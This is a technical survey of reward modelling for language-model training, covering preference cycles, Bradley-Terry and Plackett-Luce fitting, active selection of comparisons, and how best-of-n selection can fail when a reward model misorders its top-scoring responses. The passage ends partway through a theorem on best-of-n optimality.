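- Labeller 1: A, B, C, D
- Labeller 2: A, C, D, B
- Labeller 3: A, D, B, C

All three labellers put A first, but two prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B. Each labeller is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a cycle with three responses in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

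Response A is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. A reward model that scores A highest would have perfect top-1 accuracy on these four responses. No reward model could have perfect pairwise accuracy, because any order of B, C and D contradicts the majority on at least one pair, so the best possible score is five pairs out of six. In such a case, it is meaningful to aim for the top response but not for a complete ranking.

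However, best-of-n selection may not draw A, and there is no Condorcet winner among B, C and D. The same problem arises in dueling bandits, where a learner picks two options at a time and observes which one wins. One solution is to score each option by its average chance of winning, called its Borda score. Another is to choose at random. If a system gives B, C and D with equal probability, none of the three beats it more than half the time, whereas a system that always gives B would lose to D two times out of three.

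Munos and colleagues build a training method on this idea. They train a preference model to predict the chance that a person prefers one response over another. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, because if two players both used it, neither could win more often by switching. In the version that worked best, the policy generates one response and a mixture of the policy and the reference policy generates another. The reward is the predicted chance that the policy's response is preferred.

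In summarisation comparisons judged by Google's language model PaLM 2 Large, one of the policies trained this way beat a policy trained on a reward model about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't treat this as proof that their method is better, because the policies were trained with different models of human preference and nobody had tuned the settings carefully.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy randomises among several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They also prove that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

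They also argue that cycles are almost inevitable. They assume that each labeller builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. With at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely. With three labellers and n responses, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so it is about a tenth as likely with a hundred times as many responses.

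This is weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem. In a ranking process like this, the chance that a labeller puts one response above another depends only on the two responses' weights, as in the Bradley-Terry model. With enough labellers, the majority would almost always favour the response with the greater weight, and the cycles would disappear. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel judging many responses will have cyclic majority preferences, which could happen even if the population has a consistent order. It doesn't show how often real populations have cyclic preferences about responses, which is an empirical question.

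### Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to a cycle

A developer can still train a Bradley-Terry reward model on cyclic preferences, but its scores will depend on which pairs the labellers saw. Munos and colleagues prove this for a developer who has unlimited data and draws both responses in each pair from the same distribution. Training then settles on scores that correctly predict how often each response beats others drawn from that distribution. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, every distribution that includes all the responses leads to the same score differences, but if it is wrong, some change in the distribution will change the scores.

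The change can reverse the order. Suppose A beats each of the other responses 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, C beats D 60% of the time, and D beats B 60% of the time. The table gives the average win rates under two ways of sampling, where a response is counted as winning half its comparisons with itself.

| Response | Equal sampling | 70% D, 10% each of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53.8% | 54.5% |
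| B | 56.3% | 46.5% |
| C | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| D | 48.8% | 49.5% |

A higher win rate means a higher fitted score. With equal sampling, the reward model ranks the responses B, A, D, C. When D dominates the sample, it ranks them A, C, D, B. B falls from first to last even though the labellers' preferences haven't changed. Equal sampling also places B above the Condorcet winner, because B's large victories over C outweigh its narrow losses to A and D. So even with unlimited data, the usual loss may not find the best response when one exists.

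A preference model avoids this in principle, because the chance that a person prefers B to C doesn't depend on how often people are asked to compare them. With limited data, the model will still be less accurate on kinds of pairs that are rare in that data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the cheaper target is the right one

The results on how many comparisons a learner needs to find the best option, or to rank them all, assume that it has a fixed set of options and can compare the same ones repeatedly. A reward model is used in a different setting. Once InstructGPT's labellers had ranked the responses to a prompt, nobody needed a reward model to find the best of them. The reward model was for responses that no labeller had seen, often to new prompts. So even if finding the best response takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, these results don't justify the conclusion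 that a reward model should aim for the best response.

The savings also depend on using earlier results to choose each comparison. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) cite a crowdsourcing dataset on which an adaptive method ranked the items almost as well as a non-adaptive one while using only 3% of the comparisons. A developer who collects all the comparisons before training can't stop asking about a response once it is clearly poor.

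Bandit problems are closer to reward modeling when the options share features. *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (Gupta, Saha and Katariya, 2021) assumes that an option's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as numbers describing the text and picture of an advertisement. Each comparison then gives the learner information about the weights, and therefore about every other option. Finding the best option takes at most about d²/gap² pairwise comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and the gap is the smallest difference in reward between the best option and any other. The number of options has little effect on this bound and could even be infinite.

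Gupta and colleagues note that when options share features, sampling those already known to be poor can help to find the best one. For example, comparing two wrong answers that differ only in whether they cite sources can show how much labellers value sources, which may decide between two excellent answers. An elimination method would have discarded both wrong answers. A learner that knows the feature weights exactly can also rank every option, including those it has never sampled, so finding the best response and ranking them all no longer require separate sets of judgements.

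More recent work still uses a fixed set of options. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, combine ratings of single options with comparisons and cite language model training as a motivation. They assume that the learner knows every option's features and can query the same options repeatedly. A neural reward model, however, has to learn useful features from the comparisons, so choosing which pairs to label becomes a problem of experimental design.

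Near-ties still take many judgements to separate, as in the simpler theory. Separating two responses that satisfy 50% and 49% of labellers would take about 20,000 judgements of each, and choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.01 of true reward. A developer has good reason to use those judgements on other prompts, whether the goal is to find the best response or to rank them all.

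## Choosing comparisons and losses when the model must generalise

A reward model has to score responses that no labeller has seen, so a comparison is useful mostly for what it reveals about other responses. Most of the theory assumes that a response's true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, θ · φ(x, y), with unknown weights θ. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers it computes just before its last layer. Under this assumption, the outcome of a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features.

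This is why comparing two wrong answers, one with sources and one without, can help to choose between two excellent ones. The comparison doesn't help if labellers value sources only in accurate answers, because the weight learned from the wrong answers would not apply to the excellent ones. The theory assumes that the right features are given, so this problem does not arise in it.

### Choosing the pairs in advance

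In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) start with a pool of prompts, each with several responses, and choose which T pairs to have labelled before seeing any labels. They judge the resulting reward model by its simple regret on the prompt where it does worst. They reject best-arm identification because the gap between two responses can be arbitrarily small, so the idea of a single best response hardly applies.

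Their method uses a standard measure of uncertainty. Let z be the difference between two responses' features, and let V be the sum of zzᵀ over all labelled pairs. The uncertainty about a new pair's reward difference is proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is that pair's feature difference. Suppose the two features are accuracy, measured in points, and sources, which is 1 if the response cites any and 0 if not. After 100 comparisons that vary only sources and 4 that vary only accuracy, by one point each, this expression equals 0.1 for sources and 0.5 for a point of accuracy, so the next comparison should vary accuracy.

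This calculation doesn't depend on how good the responses are. Comparing two excellent responses with nearly identical features adds almost nothing to V, and Scheid and colleagues use this case to show that comparing good responses with each other can be a poor strategy.

An optimal design divides the T judgements among the pairs to minimise the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz implies that this uncertainty can be reduced to √(d/T), however many responses the pool contains. Scheid and colleagues find a nearly optimal design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the pair with the most remaining uncertainty.

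The bound on regret follows in three steps.

1. If the reward model picks B when A is best, it must have scored B at least as high as A. The loss is therefore no larger than the error in its estimate of the difference between them.
2. That error is at most the uncertainty about the pair, √(d/T), multiplied by the overall error in the weights, which is about √d.
3. Simple regret therefore falls as d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

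Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The constant is about 30 in their upper bound and about 0.002 in their lower bound, so the results show how quickly the loss falls but give little information about its size.

The second step applies to every pair in the pool, including pairs without the best response, so any two responses whose true rewards differ by more than the bound are ranked correctly. A design for low simple regret therefore also ranks the whole pool, up to the same tolerance and with the same labels. With a fixed set of unrelated options, ranking within a tolerance took a logarithmic factor more comparisons than finding a near-best option. Shared features remove that difference in this worst-case analysis.

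The guarantee covers only prompts that were in the pool when the developer chose the pairs. Scheid and colleagues show that no method can ensure that the regret shrinks if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary can choose them.

### Responses that the data don't cover

Many developers must use comparisons that somebody else collected. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the maximum likelihood estimate from such comparisons converges to the true weights only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. They construct a problem with four responses in which picking the one that the estimate scores highest loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons the developer has.

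Suppose A is a plain answer, B adds sources and C is written in verse, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2. Labellers have compared A with B thousands of times, but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C had a 12% chance of winning that comparison. If it did win, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score the model allows, and a system that picks the top response will return C, whose reward is 3 lower than B's. The expected loss in reward is therefore 0.36, and more comparisons of A with B will never reduce it.

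Zhu and colleagues fix this by choosing pessimistically. Each response's pessimistic score is the lowest reward, relative to a well-covered reference such as A, that it gets under any weights that still fit the data. The system picks the response with the highest score. B's score is slightly below 1 and C's is far below 0, so the system picks B. In the four-response problem, the loss now falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the loss also shrank under the pessimistic rule, but not under the ordinary one.

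The pessimistic rule would have rejected C even if C had been excellent. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover the difference between the best response and the reference. Poor responses don't need this coverage, because uncertainty only lowers their scores. So if the selection rule accounts for uncertainty, a developer can find a good top response with less complete data than a correct ranking would require. Ordinary best-of-n ignores uncertainty and returns the response with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning partly accounts for uncertainty by keeping the policy close to responses that the data cover.

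### Asking only what could change an answer

An optimal design fixed in advance can request labels for pairs whose order is already clear. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) choose pairs as the labels come in. Their practical rule computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference and selects the pair whose margin of error exceeds the estimated difference by the most.

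Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. A rule based only on uncertainty would select the first pair for labelling, although its order is already settled. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first pair 2 − 3 = −1 and the second 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it selects the second. In their example, there are d unrelated pairs, one with a reward difference of ε and the rest with a difference of 1. Ordering every pair correctly takes on the order of d/ε² labels if they are spread evenly, but d + 1/ε² with their rule. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

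Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly. They argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, and that a model with zero simple regret can identify the best of three responses but still misorder the other two. This assumes that the full ranking matters, but a developer who only ever uses the top response doesn't need the order of the other two. Their rule also uses many labels on near-ties, where a mistake loses little true reward. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to the one pair with a difference of 0.1.

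When responses share features, near-ties have the advantage that each vote can give more information about the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for a given difference in features, this information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. The product is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that splits 95 to 5, so one vote on the even pair gives about as much information as five on the lopsided one.

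Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a small language model, Gemma 2, and chose 50 pairs at a time. They then used each reward model to pick one of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the picks with two larger reward models. On average, the rule did better than five other ways of choosing pairs at all three labelling budgets and under both evaluation models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Aiming to order every pair correctly therefore seems to have improved the top choice too. None of the five alternatives concentrated on likely winners, so the test doesn't show whether aiming directly for the best response would have worked better.

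Researchers on recommender systems had already developed a method that aims at the final choice. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010), Viappiani and Boutilier value a question by how much they expect the answer to improve the eventual recommendation. Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain, while B is worth 12 with a probability of 10% and 4 otherwise. Of options C and D, one is worth 1 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Asking the user to choose between C and D yields a full bit of information but never changes the recommendation. Asking about A and B yields only 0.47 bits, but it raises the expected value of the recommendation from 10 to 10.2. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also criticises methods that maximise information, because often only a small part of that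 information is relevant to the decision.

Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if users choose without error, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Such a set is diverse, because each option should be a strong choice under some plausible view of what the user wants. Their summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), adds that the result holds approximately when users make Bradley-Terry errors. It also reports that with 506 products, a method based on this result took 0.05 seconds to find a question, while calculating the exact value of every possible question took two weeks.

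The theorem limits the case for comparing poor responses because, with one user and a fixed catalogue, no single question is better than asking about the strongest candidates. But a reward model must choose well on future prompts, and the best responses to those prompts may differ from one another in ways that the best responses to current prompts don't. Comparing poor responses that differ in those ways can then improve the final choice. The theorem also covers only one question at a time, and picking the best question at each step need not produce the best series.

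### Losses for rankings and for top choices

A developer also has to choose what a labeller reports about a set of responses, and which loss to train on. The Bradley-Terry model extends to longer rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce. It describes the same repeated picking from the remaining responses as in the theorem on cycles, with exp(score) as each response's weight. If a, b, c and d are the exponentials of the scores of responses A to D, the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

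a/(a + b + c + d) · b/(b + c + d) · c/(c + d)

The first factor is the probability that A is chosen as the best of the four. If the label names only the best response, the loss is the negative logarithm of this factor alone. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the factors are 64%, 67% and 73%, so the full ranking has a probability of 31%.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, while a label that names A as the best contains only the three pairs with A. But with these scores, labellers would name A only 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. Each response is named about 2.7 times as often as the next because their scores differ by 1. If the model is right, top choices alone can therefore recover the whole order and even the utilities. The lower part of the order takes longer to learn, because only 12% of these labels help to separate C from D.

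Bandit theory gives a similar result for options without shared features. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that a learner who sees only the winner of each set can find a nearly correct ranking of all n options from about (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) choices. This number is the same for sets of any size, including pairs. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) finds that larger sets don't help in finding a near-best option either, unless the labeller also ranks the runners-up. In the hard cases the options are nearly tied, so each one rarely wins a large set.

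When developers have full rankings, they can use the Plackett-Luce likelihood or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge, and that the full likelihood is more accurate with enough data. In their simulations, its advantage was larger for rankings of nine than of four. That advantage may not hold in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reports that Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into pairs was faster and worked better empirically.

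Choosing which sets of responses to rank is harder than choosing pairs, because 100 responses can form 3.9 million sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) make optimal design feasible by searching randomly chosen parts of the problem at each step.

A developer can also give mistakes at the top of the scale more weight in the loss. *Selective Matching Losses* (Shamir and Warmuth, 2025) shows how to construct losses that are most sensitive in a chosen range of scores. In an exponential version, overrating a response by one point gives a loss of 0.7 if its true score is 0 and 14.4 if it is 3. Rating a true 0 as a 3 gives a loss of 16.1. The loss is therefore small for small errors among poor responses, but large when the model scores a poor response as excellent. Counting good examples more often wouldn't add that large penalty for overrated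 poor responses. In this form, the method needs a numerical target for each response, which an ordinary comparison doesn't supply.

There is little evidence that weighting the top improves reward models. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, trained a small model to score explanations at five quality levels and compared several losses:

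| Loss | What it compares | Rank correlation | Top-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Individual scores | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Bradley-Terry | Pairs | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| RankNet | Pairs | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ApproxNDCG | The order, with more weight at the top | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ListNet | Top-choice probabilities for the whole set | 0.92 | 1.00 |

ApproxNDCG did better than the pairwise losses but worse than ListNet, even on NDCG, the measure it approximates, which gives the most weight to the top ranks. A policy trained on the ListNet scores also produced better explanations than one trained on the Bradley-Terry scores (4.1 out of 5 against 3.2). But templates supplied the responses for four of the five quality levels, which makes the levels much easier to tell apart than real responses. RankNet and Bradley-Terry also use the same loss for a pair in their standard forms, so their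 different results must come from some other part of the training.

### What a model learns from best-of-n labels

Many developers build training pairs by sampling n responses, picking the best, and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such pairs when the choice of the best response is always correct. They begin with a simplified version of the procedure that draws the rejected response independently from the reference policy π₀.

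1. Let P(y) be the probability that y is the best of n samples. The data then contain "y beats y′" in proportion to P(y) · π₀(y′), and "y′ beats y" in proportion to P(y′) · π₀(y).
2. The Bradley-Terry loss sets the score difference to the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers. The learned reward of y is therefore log(P(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt.
3. Let F be y's quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that are worse than y. If y is one of the n samples, it is the best when the other n − 1 are all worse, which has probability Fⁿ⁻¹.
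4. Any of the n samples could be y, so for continuous rewards the ratio P(y)/π₀(y) is n · Fⁿ⁻¹. The learned reward is (n − 1) · log F plus a constant.

This reward rises with F over the whole range, so it orders every pair of responses correctly. A developer who labels only the best response in each set can therefore still train a model that ranks the others. Even a mediocre response is sometimes the best of a weak set, and the model can learn its rank from how often this happens.

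The score differences are finite because some training pairs are reversed. An independently drawn response is better than the best of n others with probability 1/(n + 1), which is a third for n = 2 and 6% for n = 16. These reversals have the same effect as labellers' mistakes in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The learned differences are smallest among the top responses. The table shows these differences for three pairs, with the two responses in each pair nine percentiles apart. In the last two columns, the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of n responses.

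| Percentiles | Best against independent, n = 2 | Best against independent, n = 16 | Best against worst, n = 2 | Best against worst, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 1.43 | 2.40 | 36.0 |
| 55th and 46th | 0.18 | 2.68 | 0.36 | 5.4 |
| 10th and 1st | 2.30 | 34.5 | 2.40 | 36.0 |

Labelling only the best response thus produces a reward model that separates bad responses from terrible ones far more widely than excellent ones from good ones. Labelling the worst response as well makes the gaps at the top and bottom symmetrical. The scores aren't calibrated utilities in either case, because the gap between two responses depends on the share of the reference policy's responses that fall between them. A response at the 99th percentile therefore gets the same lead over one at the 90th whether it is slightly or vastly better.

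In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same set as the best one. The chosen response is then always better, so the loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, as it does when labellers never disagree. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the learned differences approach, as n grows, those learned when the rejected response is drawn independently.

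### How many candidates to use

A larger n widens the learned differences, or margins, so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse the ranking of a pair. But it also reduces what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons the model will later have to make. The best of n responses comes from the bottom half of the reference policy's output with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 25% for n = 2 and one in 65,536 for n = 16. A dataset with n = 16 therefore contains almost no comparisons between two responses from the bottom half.

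They conclude that developers should use a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when labels are plentiful. In simulations, n = 2 did at least as well as larger values once there were 8,192 training pairs, and with 131,072 pairs it gave up to 10% higher accuracy than n = 8. On real prompts, with another reward model supplying the labels, a large n again helped when there were few pairs. Smaller values caught up as the data grew but never did better, perhaps because the test pairs didn't cover the full range of quality. Training on 2,048 pairs built with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs built with n = 2, but the n = 2 set needed half as many generated responses.

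The advice for scarce labels depends on how much work it takes to find the best of 16 responses. A simple tournament takes n − 1 comparisons, or 15, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues give a maximum of log₂ n, or 4, but that is the number of rounds. With 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with n = 2. A large n therefore saves labelling effort only if picking the best of 16 takes less work than four ordinary comparisons. That is plausible for images, which a labeller can take in at a glance, but much less so for long written answers.

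Changing which responses are sampled can help even if n stays the same. A margin grows with the share of responses that fall between the two being compared, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend sampling more responses from the quality range between those that are most important to distinguish. They tested this with n = 4 on a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable responses. Sampling more responses from around the 15th percentile of quality made the reward model more accurate, while sampling more from around the 85th made it substantially less accurate.

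## What best-of-n selection takes from a reward model

A reward model can order typical responses well and still make mistakes among the few it scores highest. Best-of-n selection returns one of those few, so its results depend on a small part of what the model has learned. A short formula gives the size of that part for each n.

### Average reward as a weighted average over ranks

Suppose the reference policy's responses to a prompt are in order of the reward model's score. Let u be a response's quantile in this order, so a response at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the responses at quantile u. If the reward model's order is correct, Q never falls as u rises. As in the analysis of best-of-n labels, the winner's quantile has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, although the quantiles now measure the reward model's score and not true quality. Averaging Q(u) with this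 weight gives the result of best-of-n:

average true reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues analyzed best-of-n using score quantiles (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). Gui, Shao and colleagues built on this analysis to work out when extra samples do harm (*Whether or Where?*, 2026).

The formula uses only the order of the scores. As n grows, the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards u = 1, so the order at the top matters most. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

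| n | Winner from top 10% | Winner from top 1% | Average true reward in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.08 |

In one example, a response's true reward equals its quantile under the reward model's score, except that the highest-scoring 1% of responses are worthless. The reward model orders 98% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n selection works best with only 9 or 10 samples. With 64 samples it is barely better than choosing at random, and with 256 it is far worse.

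An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the current leader. For any quantile u, the chance that the first n samples all score below u and the next scores above u is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The benefit of the 10th sample therefore depends most on whether Q is rising around the 90th percentile, and that of the 100th on whether Q is rising around the 99th.

Gui and colleagues also prove that a reward model fault affecting only the top fraction δ of responses can change the average reward by at most nδ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fault in the top 1% can lower the average reward by at most 0.04 at n = 4. For the same reason, a developer who tests a reward model on 32 responses per prompt learns very little about its top 0.1%.

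### When more samples do harm

Extra samples can lower the average true reward only if Q falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve never changes direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve also has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help.

Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that the curve has at most one turn for any bounded true reward. This can't be right. Suppose responses are worth 1 if they fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem needs a condition on the shape of Q like the one Gui and colleagues impose.

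Whether Q falls depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose half the responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus a random error. A response that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5, so it is more likely to be good if an error of 4 is more probable than an error of 5. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good.

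| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 | 82% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Laplace, with a scale of 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, with 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 1.5 for bad ones | 69% | 12% | nearly 0% |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is less likely than the last by a growing factor. A very high score is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a good response, and best-of-n keeps improving as n grows, but slowly. If true rewards vary continuously up to a maximum, the shortfall from that maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from 16 to 65,536.

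The probability of a Laplace error falls by the same factor with each additional unit of size, so every score above 1 is equally strong evidence that a response is good. As n grows, the chance that best-of-n picks a good response therefore levels off, at 73% in this example. Extra samples then use more computing time but do no harm.

Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so extreme errors are rare but much more common than under the normal curve. An error of 20 is nearly as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of a good response. The top-scoring responses are then hardly better than average, and best-of-n falls back towards the result of choosing at random. In this example, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 11. With 5 degrees of freedom, which gives lighter tails, it is between 22 and 24.

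If the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other smooth error density, there is a distribution of true rewards with only two values for which Q falls somewhere. Even a rare source of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings the average back to that of a random choice, although this takes more samples the rarer the source is.

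These results assume that the errors are equally large for good and bad responses. Without that assumption, the outcome is much worse, as the last row of the table shows. With normal errors, the log-probability of a very high score depends mainly on the squared score divided by the error variance, and the true reward affects only a smaller term. As n grows, best-of-n therefore comes closer to always selecting responses from the reward level with the largest error variance. If that is the lowest level, a large n gives worse responses than choosing at random.

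Gui and colleagues simulated this case with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. When scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true rewards, the average reward peaked at n = 4, then dropped 1.94 by n = 512, to below the random-choice average of 0. When the correlation was 0.8, the peak moved to n = 32 and the drop shrank to 0.60. The reward model with the 0.8 correlation had a rank accuracy, the paper's measure of average ranking quality, of 83%. In these simulations, better average ranking delayed and reduced the decline within the range tested but did not remove its cause.

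### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow normal curves, the highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. A higher mean for right answers gives them a fixed lead, but a larger standard deviation for wrong answers gives those an advantage that grows with n. The two maxima are level at about

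n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations 0.4 apart, n* is exp(3.125), or about 23. The estimate is sensitive to these inputs, and halving the gap between the standard deviations to 0.2 raises it to about 268,000.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best n. For example, suppose half the answers are right, and scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones. Integrating the best-of-n formula numerically gives an accuracy of 50% at n = 1, which peaks at 67% around n = 7 and then falls to 65% at n = 23, 56% at n = 100 and 49% at n = 256. The formula for n* gives about 23, more than three times the best n, although using it would lower accuracy by only about 2 or 3 percentage points.

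Their analysis also shows that average ranking quality matters when going from one sample to two. The second sample helps exactly when pairwise accuracy is above one half, meaning that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. When n is very large, the result depends on the tails instead.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model to see which case real reward models resemble. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. If scores were exactly normally distributed, best-of-n would eventually fail wherever wrong answers had the wider spread. The n at which it failed would depend on the differences in average and spread, and for many problems it could be larger than anyone would use.

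### A test on public data

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in PPE, a public dataset from 2024 with 32 responses to each prompt. It covers mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, and a program can check every answer. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, which gave 65 pairs of model and task. For each pair, they subtracted the share of correct answers among all 32 responses from the share among the four highest-scoring ones. A negative result means that the responses the reward model scored highest were correct less often than average.

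This happened in six of the 65 pairs, all of them in coding. In four of the six, picking a response at random was better than best-of-n for any n above 1. Among the reward models with the clearest results, Starling-7B had the lowest rank accuracy, ordering only 39% of the programs correctly, and best-of-32 lowered its accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to include documentation and to run without a syntax error.

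The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The reward model Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. A developer who tests a reward model on one language model's responses therefore can't assume the result holds for another's.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the top four could show when to limit n. They split each task's prompts in half. If the top four were worse than average on one half, the researchers chose the best n on that half and tried it on the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. To judge the warning signs, they also identified the cases where a limit chosen on one half clearly helped on the other. This happened in nine of the 130 resulting cases, eight of them in coding.

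The result for the top four predicted where a limit helped with an AUC of 0.983, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case where a limit helped had a worse result than one where it didn't. Rank accuracy, which averages over the whole order, had an AUC of 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, which includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the top-four result is the better predictor.

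The six reward models that failed at the top of these rankings also ranked poorly overall, with rank accuracies between 39% and 54%. A developer who had checked only rank accuracy would have had good reason to avoid all six. This weakens the claim that average ranking quality is the wrong measure for best-of-n, although the claim holds in principle, since a reward model can order 98% of pairs correctly and still make best-of-256 pick bad responses.

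However, the test couldn't detect the most worrying kind of failure. With 32 responses per prompt, the top four make up an eighth of the sample, so a fault in the top 1% would hardly show. Nine positive cases are also too few to distinguish between two good predictors. In a further experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight best-of-n curves had a statistically clear decline. This is better evidence that current practice is safe at moderate n, but only for mathematics and these four models.

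### Two theorems about whether best-of-n is optimal

Two theoretical papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about best-of-n. Both analyze how much worse it does than a better policy π\* when the developer can only sample from the reference policy π₀ and score the samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses, and they measure the loss in expected true reward. Their results depend on coverage, C, which is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over π\*'s responses. If π\* picks evenly from the best 1% of responses, C is 100. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from best-of-n is at most a constant times

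C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε

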